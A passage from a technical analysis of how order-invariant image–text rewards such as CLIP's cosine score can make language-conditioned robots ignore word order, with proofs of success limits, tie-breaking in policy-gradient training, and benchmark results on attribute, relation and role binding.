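If the robot's starting position moves by two steps, it goes from always failing to always succeeding, although the instruction and the reward stay the same. A developer who tested the robot only from position 2 would conclude that it understands the instruction.

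Suppose that on the original tray task the red cube lies further away than the other pieces and takes one extra time step to fetch. The two trays in the class that need the red cube then have a return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$, while the two with the blue cube and the red sphere still have a return of 0.9. An optimal robot therefore never touches the red cube, so the user never gets the requested tray. Anything else that lowers the return for trays with the red cube has the same effect as distance.

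The scene in which the robot starts can also be the closest member of the class. Suppose the tray already holds the blue sphere on the left and the red cube on the right, and the user asks for "red cube left of blue sphere". The robot can now take pieces off the tray, and the order-invariant reward is 1 after every time step in which the tray's multiset matches the instruction's. If the robot does nothing, it gets 1 at every step, so its return is $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$. To rearrange the pieces, it has to take one off, move the other across and put the first one back. The tray holds only one piece after each of the first two moves, so the robot misses discounted rewards of 1 and 0.9, and its return is 8.1.

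Doing nothing is therefore the only optimal behaviour, and it earns full reward. A reward for the correct order would give the robot 0 for doing nothing and 8.1 for rearranging the pieces. This problem affects any task that consists entirely of rearranging visible objects, such as sorting five different blocks in a row. All 120 orders of the blocks have the same multiset, so the robot can never earn more reward by reordering them.

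### A limit on the success rate

Suppose users request $k$ goals equally often, all the goals have the same multiset, and no final scene fulfils more than one of them. A policy that sees the scene but only the multiset of the goal has the same input for all $k$ goals, so it behaves in the same way for all of them. Let $p_i$ be the probability that its final scene fulfils goal $i$. Because the goals exclude one another, these probabilities add up to at most 1, and the average success rate is

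$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

The limit is 1/4 for the four goals in the tray's class and 1/14,400 for a row of five pieces with different colours and shapes. These limits don't depend on the reward, so a policy that sees only the multiset could not exceed them even if it were trained with a perfect reward.

This limit applies to the average user, whereas the earlier worst-case loss on the tray was for the user who fares worst. On the track with two users, the limit is 1/2. An optimal policy that starts at position 0 reaches it, because one user always gets the right tray and the other never does.

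If users request some goals more often than others, the highest success rate for a robot that ignores word order is the share of the most common goal. When 70% of users want the red cube left of the blue sphere, a robot that always builds this arrangement succeeds 70% of the time, but the other users never get what they asked for. The robot would also score 70% on a test that draws instructions in the same proportions, even though it ignores word order.

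A policy can do better if its input includes more than the multiset. If the input takes $c$ different values across the $k$ goals, the success probabilities of goals that share a value add up to at most 1, so the limit rises to $c/k$. Two of the tray's four instructions begin with "red" and two with "blue", so a policy that also receives the first word can succeed half the time. One that receives the first two words can always succeed.

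### Why reading the sentence doesn't pay

A policy that reads the full sentence could succeed every time, but a reward with goal-side invariance gives all the instructions in a class the same return function $J$. When users request them equally often, training maximises

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} J(\pi_i),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the robot's behaviour for instruction $i$. The sum doesn't change if two instructions exchange their behaviours. On the tray, with a reward that also ignores order in the scene, a robot that builds the right tray for every instruction earns as much as one that always builds the mirror image, or one that builds the same tray for everyone.

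On the track, a robot can even earn a higher return by ignoring the instruction than by following it. Suppose half the users want the tray on the left and half want it on the right. From position 0, a robot that obeys every instruction has an average return of (0.810 + 0.656)/2 = 0.733, while one that always goes left has a return of 0.810. Training on this reward would teach a pretrained policy that already understood the two instructions to disregard the difference between them.

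If the network also trains on instructions whose goals the reward does distinguish, it has to recognise at least some words, and it might extend what it learns to word order. But the correct extension would earn no more reward than a wrong one.

### Near-ties

Real image–text scores rarely tie exactly, and a robot that optimises perfectly always builds the highest-scoring arrangement on the tray, even if that arrangement scores only 0.001 more than the next best.

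Differences in distance can outweigh such differences in score. On the track, the intended scene has the higher return only if its reward $x$ satisfies $0.6561x > 0.81$, so $x$ must be more than 23.5% higher than the swapped scene's reward. In general, a scene that takes $d$ extra steps has the higher return only if its reward is more than $\gamma^{-d}$ times as high.

| Extra steps | Extra reward needed, γ = 0.9 | Extra reward needed, γ = 0.99 |
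|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 23.5% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 69.4% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 186.8% | 10.6% |

In the earlier table of invented scores, where only the goal side ignored order, the requested tray scored 0.31, which is 10.7% higher than the 0.28 scored by the trays with the blue cube and the red sphere. If the red cube takes one extra time step to fetch, the requested tray's return falls to 0.81 × 0.31 = 0.251, just below the other trays' return of 0.9 × 0.28 = 0.252.

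These percentages assume that the robot earns nothing until it arrives, but a cosine reward usually gives every scene a positive score. Suppose the robot on the track collects its score at every step and can stay at a tray indefinitely, and that all scenes without a tray score 0.24. That 0.24 adds the same amount to every policy's return, so only the score above it affects which policy is optimal. If the swapped scene scores 0.28, the intended one has to score more than 0.24 + 1.235 × 0.04 = 0.289. With a reward only on arrival, it would have to score more than 0.346.

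A general bound shows how little reward is at stake in a near-tie. Suppose two rewards $R$ and $R'$ never differ by more than $\epsilon$ in a single step. The returns of any policy under the two rewards then differ by at most $\epsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \ldots) = \epsilon/(1 - \gamma)$. Let $\pi$ be optimal for $R$ and $\pi'$ for $R'$, and write $J_R$ for the expected return under $R$. Then

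$$J_R(\pi) \le J_{R'}(\pi) + \frac{\epsilon}{1 - \gamma} \le J_{R'}(\pi') + \frac{\epsilon}{1 - \gamma} \le J_R(\pi') + \frac{2\epsilon}{1 - \gamma}.$$

Using the wrong reward therefore lowers the expected return by at most $2\epsilon/(1 - \gamma)$, which is $20\epsilon$ for $\gamma = 0.9$. In *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) proved the closely related result that the optimal values $Q^*$ shift by at most $\epsilon/(1 - \gamma)$ if the transitions stay the same.

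Averaging the original reward over all the relabellings gives a symmetric reward. The four trays in the class score 0.31, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.28, which average 0.29, so $\epsilon$ is 0.02 on these trays. Only the second placement earns a reward, so the maximum loss from using the averaged reward shrinks to 2 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.036. The actual loss is at most 0.9 × (0.31 − 0.28) = 0.027. A robot that always builds one of the lowest-scoring trays in the class therefore gets about 90% of the best possible score but never fulfils the instruction.

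The bound applies to the score, not to the user's goal. The collapsed reward and the true reward differ by 1 on three of the trays, so $\epsilon = 1$ and the bound is not useful.

Chang and colleagues' full result also allows the transitions to differ. If relabelling changes an action's transition probabilities by $\epsilon_P$ in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event), this counts as much as a reward error of up to $2\gamma\epsilon_P R_{\max}/(1 - \gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a reward error of up to 0.18. Small physical asymmetries, such as one piece being slightly harder to grip, can therefore matter more than small differences in score.

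An imperfect optimiser does not always choose the better side of a near-tie. One model of such an agent is the Boltzmann-rational policy, which Skalse and colleagues define by

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta (Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s))}.$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the robot favours higher-valued actions. At position 0 on the track, a step to the left has a value of 0.810 and a step to the right 0.656. With $\beta = 10$, the odds that the robot first steps left, which is the wrong direction, are $e^{10 \times 0.154} \approx 4.7$ to 1. If the same formula is applied at every position, the robot reaches the intended scene in about 10% of its runs. It does better for this user than a perfect optimiser, which never reaches that scene.

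The invented tray scores show the reverse case, in which the score is right but the robot is too imprecise to make much use of it. The requested tray scores 0.31 − 0.28 = 0.03 more than the next best, or 0.027 after discounting. At $\beta = 10$, the robot is only $e^{0.27} \approx 1.3$ times as likely to make a first placement that leads to the requested tray as one that leads to a tray scoring 0.28.

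### What selects among tied policies

When policies tie, the learning algorithm determines which one the robot learns. Baroncini and colleagues note a similar risk when someone solves one decision problem in place of another. If the substitute has two optimal policies and only one is optimal for the original, a tie-breaking rule may pick the wrong one.

One influence is what the robot happens to try while exploring. A robot that wanders at random from position 0 on the track has a 5/8 chance of reaching the swapped scene first, because that scene is three steps away and the intended one is five. The chance is the same even if the intended scene's reward is 30% higher and going right is optimal. So a robot that stops exploring after its first success will usually settle on the wrong tray.

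From position 1, the two scenes are equally far away and random exploration favours neither, but a robot can still develop a strong preference by chance. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* simulates a learner choosing between two equally rewarded actions and a worse one. When the two good actions were equally likely at the start, early random samples pushed individual runs towards one or the other. The final policies varied more with small batches and a high learning rate. Two robots with the same reward and the same starting policy can therefore learn to build different trays.

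Initialisation, the policy with which training begins, can have a more systematic effect. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed a learner that chooses among fixed policies with probabilities

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

and adjusts the parameters $\eta_i$ by following the gradient of its expected reward. They proved that suboptimal policies die out, and that if two optimal policies start with different probabilities, the ratio between them keeps growing. The gradient for each policy is $w_i(r_i - \bar{r})$, where $r_i$ is its expected reward and $\bar{r}$ the current average. Tied policies have the same $r_i$, so the one that the learner already uses more often gets the larger update.

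For example, suppose a robot at position 1 on the track initially reaches the swapped scene in 6% of its runs, reaches the intended scene in 4%, and fails in the other 90%. For tied options $i$ and $j$, the difference $e^{-\eta_j} - e^{-\eta_i}$ stays constant during training, as does the sum of all the parameters. These two facts imply that when failures have dropped to 1%, the robot reaches the swapped scene in about 91.5% of its runs and the intended one in about 7.5%. The split among successful runs has gone from 60–40 to about 92–8, even though both scenes earn the same reward.

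Natural policy gradient methods give a different result. They measure the size of an update by how much it changes the action probabilities. Müller and Cayci proved that the continuous-time version converges to the optimal policy closest to the initial one, where distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the states that the final policy visits. For a single choice between fixed options, the ratio between tied options doesn't change, so the split stays at 60 to 40. In the tray example, a robot that starts by choosing uniformly at random ends up building each tray in the class a quarter of the time.

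How a developer runs the finished policy can also break ties. Barzdukas and colleagues found that always taking a language model's most probable output made small imbalances between its policies larger. Similarly, a robot with a 60 to 40 split between two actions at position 1 would have a 100 to 0 split if it always chose the more probable action.

When two actions are nearly equally good, a learner that starts with a low probability of choosing the better one can take a long time to favour it. In an example from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), the best of three actions started with a probability of 1% and a worse one with 5%. The learner first moved towards a suboptimal action and took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. When these two probabilities were swapped, it was close to the optimal policy after 100 iterations. When several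 actions are optimal, the convergence analysis tracks only the sum of their probabilities, so it does not establish which of them the learner will use.

There is some evidence of such effects in larger models. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Echo Chamber* that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours that language models learned in pretraining. In *EASE-KV* (2026), a policy for allocating memory reached 75.5% accuracy from a warm start and 73.5% when trained from scratch. The warm-started policy chose an adjustment of 0 in 85% of cases, whereas the one trained from scratch chose −4 in 81%. This difference in behaviour would be hard to notice from the accuracies alone.

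Barzdukas and colleagues also showed that reinforcement learning can select among behaviours a model already has. They first trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two invented characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. The questions were otherwise identical. Reinforcement learning on A questions made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to 0% on B questions. The experiment shows that a model can completely lose a behaviour that the training reward doesn't support. It does not test how training resolves ties, because Alice earned more reward than Bob.

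Inductive bias, the tendency of a network or algorithm to learn some solutions more readily than others, also matters. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues describe a preference for features that a model can easily extract from its input. A robot with this preference might choose a tray by its most conspicuous piece instead of by the order of the words.

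Designers can also build in a bias deliberately. Van der Pol and colleagues construct policies from a simplified problem, and these policies divide probability evenly among equivalent actions. With the mirror and the colour exchange built in, a robot following such a policy would build the requested tray a quarter of the time, however long it trained.

A better choice is to apply the symmetry to the instruction as well, so that swapping red and blue in the instruction swaps them in the robot's behaviour. A deterministic policy with this property and an optimal return on the tray must follow one of four rules for all four instructions: build the requested tray, its mirror image, its colour-swapped version, or the version with both changes. The order-invariant reward is still the same for all four rules. But a person could distinguish them by checking the result of a single instruction, and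 correcting the robot on that instruction would correct it on the other three.

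## Tests of image–text scores on swapped descriptions

In the usual test of goal-side invariance, a model scores one picture against a correct caption and a swapped one. The model passes if the correct caption scores higher, which happens 50% of the time by guessing. The test of state-side invariance keeps the caption fixed and swaps the concepts in the picture. A robot's success depends on this second comparison, because its instruction stays the same while the scene changes.

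Winoground tests caption choice and picture choice together, using two pictures and two captions per item. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) gives the chance levels as 1/4 for choosing the right caption for both pictures, 1/4 for choosing the right picture for both captions, and 1/6 for the group score, which requires all four choices to be right. The group level is higher than the 1/16 expected from four independent choices because all four depend on the same four image–text scores.

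### Attributes

The ARO benchmark, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues published in 2022, contains 28,748 cases in which the wrong caption swaps the attributes of two objects in a photograph. CLIP scored the correct caption higher in 62% of cases. BLIP and X-VLM did so in 88% and 87%, so not all image–text models of the time shared the weakness.

Lewis and colleagues tested CLIP on their coloured shapes, where every swapped description makes sense. When the picture showed one object, CLIP chose the right phrase out of five in 92% of held-out cases. When it showed two, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, the wrong phrases included "red sphere" and "yellow cube", and CLIP's accuracy dropped sharply.

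In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh object to this design. A phrase that names one object describes only part of the picture, and "yellow cube" at least mentions a feature of each object. They gave CLIP two complete captions instead, one correct and one with the colours swapped, for three sets of synthetic pictures:

| Pictures | Content | CLIP's accuracy (chance 0.50) |
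|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | two of three shapes, in eight colours | 0.56 |
| PUG:SPAR | two animals, the left one always blue or grass-covered, the right one always red or stone | 0.51 |
| PUG:SPARE | two animals, in eight colours that don't depend on position | 0.50 |

The score of 0.56 is weak evidence of any ability. When the researchers later split the CLEVR combinations into a large training set and a small test set, the unmodified CLIP scored 0.49 on the training set and 0.58 on the test set.

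### What each encoder retains

The failure could mean that the encoders lose the binding, or that they keep it but the cosine does not use it. To find out which, Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read one property from a vector. Each probe predicted the colour of one kind of object, such as the cube, from CLIP's image vector alone or its text vector alone. On combinations of objects absent from the training data, the probes' accuracy was 0.95 to 0.99 for images and 0.99 to 1.00 for captions.

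Guessing among eight colours would give an accuracy of 0.12. A stricter comparison is a probe on a vector that records only which colours and shapes are present. The two colours differ in seven out of eight CLEVR combinations, and the probe would then have to guess which one belongs to the cube. Its accuracy would be about 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 0.56.

Koishigarina and colleagues tried to produce such vectors by training new encoders only to report which colours an input contains. Probes on these control encoders reached 0.66 for pictures and 0.85 for captions. Both exceed 0.56, so the control encoders were not true bags of words. Their training did not force them to discard the binding, even though the task did not require it.

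The binding is also still present in more crowded scenes. As the number of objects rose from two to ten, accuracy stayed above 80% for captions and fell from about 90% to about 60% for pictures. In another experiment, a classifier detected a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. Comparing CLIP's scores for captions with and without the red sphere did no better than guessing.

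The information is therefore in both vectors, but the encoders store it in different directions. Koishigarina and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the text vector $\mathbf{u}$ by a single matrix $A$ before comparing it with the image vector. They trained only the matrix, using swapped captions as wrong answers. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose to 0.95 on CLEVR, 0.97 on PUG:SPAR and 0.94 on PUG:SPARE.

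CLIP thus seems close to the earlier case, where the difference between two text vectors is perpendicular to every image vector. Even if two instructions have clearly different text vectors, the reward may not distinguish them.

On Lewis and colleagues' data, where some colour–shape pairs, such as "brown cube", never appear in training, the matrix was right in only 1.29% of cases. After the researchers redistributed the same data so that every pair appeared in training, it was right in 94.3%. A matrix trained on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, also lowered CLIP's accuracy at naming the main object in ImageNet photographs from 0.56 to 0.46.

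### When a bias looks like a tie

An accuracy of 50% does not prove that the two captions have equal scores, because accuracy records only which score is higher, not by how much. Suppose caption 1 describes picture 1 and caption 2 describes picture 2, and let $s_{ij}$ be the score of picture $i$ with caption $j$. Any four scores can take the form

$$\begin{aligned} s_{11} &= \mu + a + b + c, & s_{12} &= \mu + a - b - c, \\ s_{21} &= \mu - a + b - c, & s_{22} &= \mu - a - b + c. \end{aligned}$$

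Here $\mu$ is the average, $a$ is a bias towards picture 1, $b$ is a bias towards caption 1, and $c$ is the binding signal, which raises the scores of the two correct pairs. This decomposition and the conclusions drawn from it below are elementary derivations, not published results about these benchmarks.

The model chooses the right caption for picture 1 if $b + c > 0$ and for picture 2 if $c - b > 0$. When the bias $b$ is larger than the signal $c$, the same caption wins both times, so one choice is right and the accuracy is 50%. If both choices are ties broken at random, the expected accuracy is also 50%, but $b$ and $c$ are then both zero.

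Goal-side invariance implies $b = c = 0$ and state-side invariance implies $a = c = 0$. A score that is consistently higher for the typical arrangement has neither property. It might be higher for "yellow banana and red apple" than for "red banana and yellow apple" whatever the picture shows, and so depend on word order but not on whether the caption matches the scene.

With a fixed instruction, the bias $b$ adds the same amount to both scenes' scores, so it doesn't change which scene scores higher. But if the bias $a$ is larger than $c$, even slightly, the same scene scores higher under both instructions, and a robot that optimises perfectly always builds the wrong scene for one of the two users.

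The group score helps distinguish these faults because an item passes only if $c$ exceeds the size of both biases. Small random differences around a tie would meet this condition in 16.7% of items, whereas consistent biases larger than the signal would never meet it.

*Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2026) reports group scores on BiSCoR-Ctrl, a benchmark with 1,000 test items each for swapped colours, sizes, materials and quantities. It includes two newer families of encoders, Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder. Each cell of the table gives two group scores in percent, the first using the ordinary cosine and the second using a method that compares parts of the picture with parts of the caption.

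| Encoder | Colour | Size | Material | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.5 → 76.5 | 0.2 → 4.7 | 0.7 → 15.7 | 3.3 → 2.5 |
| Perception Encoder, base | 5.9 → 91.3 | 10.9 → 16.9 | 7.7 → 55.5 | 9.4 → 15.3 |
| Perception Encoder, giant | 5.8 → 97.4 | 1.0 → 6.7 | 2.6 → 92.1 | 5.8 → 15.5 |
| SigLIP 2, base | 3.7 → 94.9 | 9.6 → 7.1 | 1.5 → 68.3 | 3.1 → 20.2 |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 6.0 → 96.2 | 6.6 → 18.1 | 2.4 → 91.7 | 4.4 → 19.7 |

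With the ordinary cosine, every encoder scores below the chance level of 16.7% on every edit, which purely random differences would not produce. Either the biases usually exceed the binding signal, or the signal often points the wrong way.

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, proposed a score that is unaffected by the biases. It counts an item as correct if the two right pairs have a higher total than the two wrong ones, $s_{11} + s_{22} > s_{12} + s_{21}$, or equivalently $c > 0$. Guessing now succeeds half the time, so part of any improvement comes from the easier criterion. On ColorSwap, a benchmark of 300 items with swapped colours, one version of CLIP had a group score of 12.0% and a matching score of 77.7%. So in about two thirds of the items, its binding signal was correct but smaller than one of the biases. The best SigLIP encoder in the comparison scored 37.0% and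 91.3%, respectively.

These results show that CLIP's score is not strictly order-invariant on such pictures. But a high matching score does not mean the model provides a usable reward, because the matching procedure is given both pictures and both captions and relies on their pairing off. A robot with the ordinary cosine reward still compares $s_{11}$ with $s_{21}$, where the bias $a$ can outweigh the signal.

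A designer could remove this bias by subtracting the score for the swapped instruction. For instruction 1, the reward would then be $s_{11} - s_{12} = 2(b + c)$ for picture 1 and $s_{21} - s_{22} = 2(b - c)$ for picture 2. The correct picture gets the higher reward exactly when $c > 0$, so on ColorSwap this CLIP model would rank the two pictures correctly in 77.7% of items. But the designer would have to know in advance which swaps' scores to subtract, and a row of five pieces has thousands of possible swaps.

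CLIP's binding signal seems weaker still on Koishigarina and colleagues' synthetic pictures. If a set contains each scene and its swapped version equally often, caption biases cancel in the averages, and the difference between the mean scores of the correct and swapped captions is the average of $2c$. The researchers found that the two means were the same before they applied their matrix. This is better evidence for a missing signal than an accuracy of 0.50, although positive and negative signals could cancel in the average.

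Word order affects CLIP's scores somewhat. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, searched about a million video frames with 190 queries. Shuffling the words of shortened queries changed which frames ranked highest, but less than dropping words did. Adding a full stop also changed the rankings, so a difference between two scores does not show that the encoder captures how word order changes meaning.

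### Matching parts instead of wholes

The second numbers in the table come from a procedure that leaves the encoders unchanged. Miranda and colleagues cut each picture into many overlapping crops and divided the caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog", while also keeping the whole caption. They scored each phrase by its best-matching crop, then averaged the scores.

This is close to the earlier suggestion of treating "red cube" as one element instead of two. It works very well for colours, and for materials in the larger encoders, but accuracy on sizes remains near or below chance. This is probably partly because the procedure enlarges every crop to the same dimensions, so a small cube can fill as much of its crop as a large one. The encoder must also process up to 270 crops per picture, so using the method as a reward at every time step would take a lot of computation.

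Miranda and colleagues also trained a small network to compare the encoders' vectors for image patches and words directly. It raised the average group score on BiSCoR-Ctrl from 8.5% to 30.0% for the base Perception Encoder, and from 1.4% to 15.1% for CLIP. CLIP's improved score is still below chance. When they instead retrained all of CLIP on the same captioned photographs and kept the ordinary cosine, its score stayed at 1.4%.

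### Spatial relations

*ReCLIP* (Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) tested six versions of CLIP on spatial relations in scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders. The wrong caption replaced the relation with its opposite, as in "a blue sphere to the left of a red cylinder" and "a blue sphere to the right of a red cylinder". The models chose the correct caption in 43% to 53% of 295 cases, compared with 90% to 96% in a control task where the wrong caption named an absent object. When the caption stayed fixed and the picture varied, accuracy was 49% to 52% for relations and 94% to 97% for the control.

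Random guessing on 295 cases scores between 44% and 56% about 95% of the time. The lowest result is just outside this range. The test is too small to rule out a slight real ability in any of the six models.

Ignoring word order can't explain these results, because this edit changes the caption's multiset of words, though not the scene's multiset of objects. The failure is consistent with an image encoder that doesn't use position, or with text vectors that barely differ between "left" and "right", as earlier work on CLIP found.

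ARO's relation test swaps the two objects instead, as in "the dog is behind the tree" and "the tree is behind the dog". CLIP scored 56% on spatial relations and BLIP 66%. The later What'sUp benchmark gives each picture four captions with different spatial relations. CLIP scored 31% on it, where chance is 25%. Its score stayed at 31% when Koishigarina and colleagues trained their matrix on swapped attributes, but rose to 54% when they trained the matrix on half of the What'sUp data. Fixing attribute binding evidently doesn't fix spatial relations, although a linear map can recover some of those too.

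### Roles and the problem of text-only solutions

ARO also tests verbs, as in the earlier pair of captions about the horse and the grass. CLIP chose the right caption in 61% of these cases and BLIP in 56%. Another model, Flava, was right in 25% of all ARO's relation cases, including spatial ones. Tied scores would have made it right about 50% of the time, so Flava must have scored the two captions differently and usually favoured the wrong one.

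CLIP's 61% may overstate how well it distinguishes roles, because some of the wrong captions are implausible whatever the picture shows. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 CLIP models with two programs given only the captions, one scoring plausibility and the other grammar. The text-only programs achieved the best result on nine of ten existing benchmark tasks. In the notation above, the bias $b$ usually favoured the correct caption.

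Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to avoid this. They asked ChatGPT to write sensible wrong captions, checked them by hand, and selected examples so that neither plausibility nor grammar scores revealed which caption was correct. For example, a caption in which a man swings a tennis racket while a group watches became one in which the group swings and the man watches. Of the 7,512 examples, 246 swap objects and 666 swap attributes.

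But the selection removed only the clues those two programs could detect. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) gave SugarCrepe's captions to other models without the pictures. They used LLaMA 2, a language model, to choose the more probable caption, and also trained text generators on image captions. The study also covers VALSE, a benchmark that includes a test of who performs an action and who undergoes it.

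| Test (chance 50%) | CLIP with the picture | LLaMA 2 without the picture | Caption generators without the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, swapped attributes | 64.0% | 69.5–71.5% | 76.7–78.8% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped objects | 61.4% | 65.9–68.7% | 72.4–75.2% |
| VALSE, swapped roles | 68.6% | 85.1–88.6% | 77.1–88.1% |

This also casts doubt on some apparent fixes. NegCLIP is a version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained with rearranged captions as wrong answers. In Miranda and colleagues' tests, this training raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped captions from 63.3% to 76.6%, about the same as the text-only generators. On BiSCoR-Ctrl, where each caption is right for one picture and wrong for the other, NegCLIP's group score was 1.8% and CLIP's was 1.4%. NegCLIP may have learned to recognise plausible captions more than to match them with pictures.

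Winoground also prevents text-only solutions, because a program that ignores the pictures must choose the same caption for both pictures and gets a group score of zero. Zhu and colleagues measured group scores of 7.3% for CLIP and 13.0% for their largest SigLIP encoder, with matching scores of 60.0% and 69.5%. These matching scores are lower than those for swapped colours, but they don't measure role inversion alone, because Winoground also swaps modifiers and numbers. *Why is Winoground Hard?* also notes that some items need non-literal reasoning or an understanding of symbols in drawings.

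### Counts

Counting tests often replace one number with another, so the two descriptions contain different words. Udandarao and colleagues report that CLIP scored 57.5%, 62.1% and 62.5% on VALSE's three counting tests, where guessing gives 50%. A language model that didn't see the pictures scored 68.0% on the first test but about 50% on the other two, so CLIP's small advantage on those two is harder to attribute to the wording.

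Gupta, Karkus and colleagues (2022) reported an informal check closer to robotics in *Foundation Models for Semantic Novelty in Reinforcement Learning*. They gave CLIP a picture of a simple grid world and two descriptions, one with the correct number of blue squares and one with the incorrect number, three. CLIP scored the correct description higher. The check used a single picture, and the wrong description introduced a new number instead of swapping two numbers.

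On BiSCoR-Ctrl, which tests true swaps, the highest group score for quantities with the ordinary cosine is 9.4%, from the base Perception Encoder. Matching crops to phrases, which repairs the score for colours, raises the best result for quantities only to 20.2%, from SigLIP 2, and lowers CLIP's score to 2.5%. Crops are poorly suited to counting because the best crop for "three cubes" would have to contain all the cubes, and a crop that contains only some of them supports a smaller number just as well.

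### Generative models as judges

An engineer can also ask a generative model, which reads the picture and text together, whether the picture shows what the caption describes. The probability of the answer "yes" then serves as the score. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, in this way:

| Benchmark | Model | Group score (chance 16.7%) | Matching score (chance 50%) |
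|---|---|---|---|
| ColorSwap | GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| ColorSwap | SmolVLM-256M | 30.0% | 80.0% |
| Winoground | GPT-4.1 | 69.8% | 91.4% |
| Winoground | SmolVLM-256M | 7.3% | 61.8% |

GPT-4.1 handles most of the colour swaps that CLIP's ordinary cosine score gets wrong. SmolVLM-256M, a much smaller generative model, does no better than the contrastive encoders, so processing picture and text together is not enough by itself. Zhu and colleagues compare GPT-4.1's 91.4% on Winoground with an estimated human score of 85.5%, but the human figure is a group score, and GPT-4.1's group score is 69.8%. Newer models probably do better.

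Generative models still make binding errors when several objects of the same kind stand close together. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as what colour the leftmost car is or where the red car is. The 9,580 questions were about photographs with groups of three to six similar objects. They counted an answer as misbinding if it was wrong for the object in question but right for another in its group. This happened in 5.8% of answers from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, 9.3% from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus, and 14% to 34% from five smaller open models. The two commercial models answered about 80% and 82% of questions correctly, so misbinding accounted for only some of their errors.

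In all seven models, 77% to 85% of the misbound answers came from a direct neighbour of the object in question. Random confusion within a group would also produce many such answers, because in a row of three, both other objects are direct neighbours of the middle one. Weighted by group size, the share expected from random confusion is about 60%. The higher observed share suggests that nearby objects interfere with each other, though less strongly than the raw percentages imply.

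Some errors about position may come from how a generative model uses its image encoder. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and Messica (2026) found that the encoder's vectors already represent the layout of the objects, and that this information extends into the background. Amplifying the layout information across the whole picture corrected failures on natural photographs in models of various sizes.

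## Why contrastive training can produce an order-invariant score

The binding signal $c$ from the swap tests has a simple form. Let $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$ be the image vectors of a scene and its swapped version, and $\mathbf{u}_1$ and $\mathbf{u}_2$ the text vectors of their captions, all scaled to length one. Adding the scores of the two correct pairs and subtracting those of the two wrong pairs gives $4c$, so

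$$c = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(\mathbf{v}_1 - \mathbf{v}_2) \cdot (\mathbf{u}_1 - \mathbf{u}_2).$$

The signal is zero if the two pictures have the same vector, if the two captions have the same vector, or if the difference between the picture vectors is perpendicular to the difference between the caption vectors. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that geometry forces the pictures to share a vector. Chen and colleagues argue that the training objective permits text encoders that give both captions the same vector. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* reports that CLIP keeps both differences but stores them in different directions. The formula above, the worked examples below and the checks of the proofs are elementary derivations, not published results.

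### What the objective rewards

CLIP trains on batches of $K$ images with their captions. For image $i$, the contrastive loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_j/\tau}},$$

where the small number $\tau$ magnifies differences between scores. A second term compares each caption with all the images in the same way. The loss is close to zero when every image scores much higher with its own caption than with the others in the batch.

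Most of the other captions in a batch describe something else entirely, so an encoder that only counts words can pick out "red cube left of blue sphere" among captions about dogs and beaches. Word order matters only when the batch also contains a rearrangement of the same words, such as "blue cube left of red sphere". An order-invariant text encoder then gives both captions the same score, and the loss for that image is at least log 2 (about 0.69).

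A batch rarely contains both a caption and its swapped version. CLIP's original batches contained 32,768 pairs. If one caption in a billion were the swapped version, it would appear in about one batch in 30,000, and ignoring word order would add only about 0.00002 to the image's average loss. Tran and Rossetto also argue that a bag-of-words signal can be enough to train a strong image model, so training does little to make the model learn how words combine.

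### Text encoders that reach the same optimum

Chen and colleagues try to prove that order-insensitive text encoders can be fully optimal. In their model, every image and its caption come from shared content, plus details that affect only the image or only the text. Each word of the caption depends on the shared content and the earlier words. They assume that the functions that turn content into images and sentences are smooth and invertible.

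The analysis covers a loss that is lower when matching images and captions have similar vectors and when the vectors are spread out. An informal corollary links its optimum to that of the contrastive loss with infinitely many training pairs. At the optimum, both encoders recover the shared content, up to an invertible change of coordinates.

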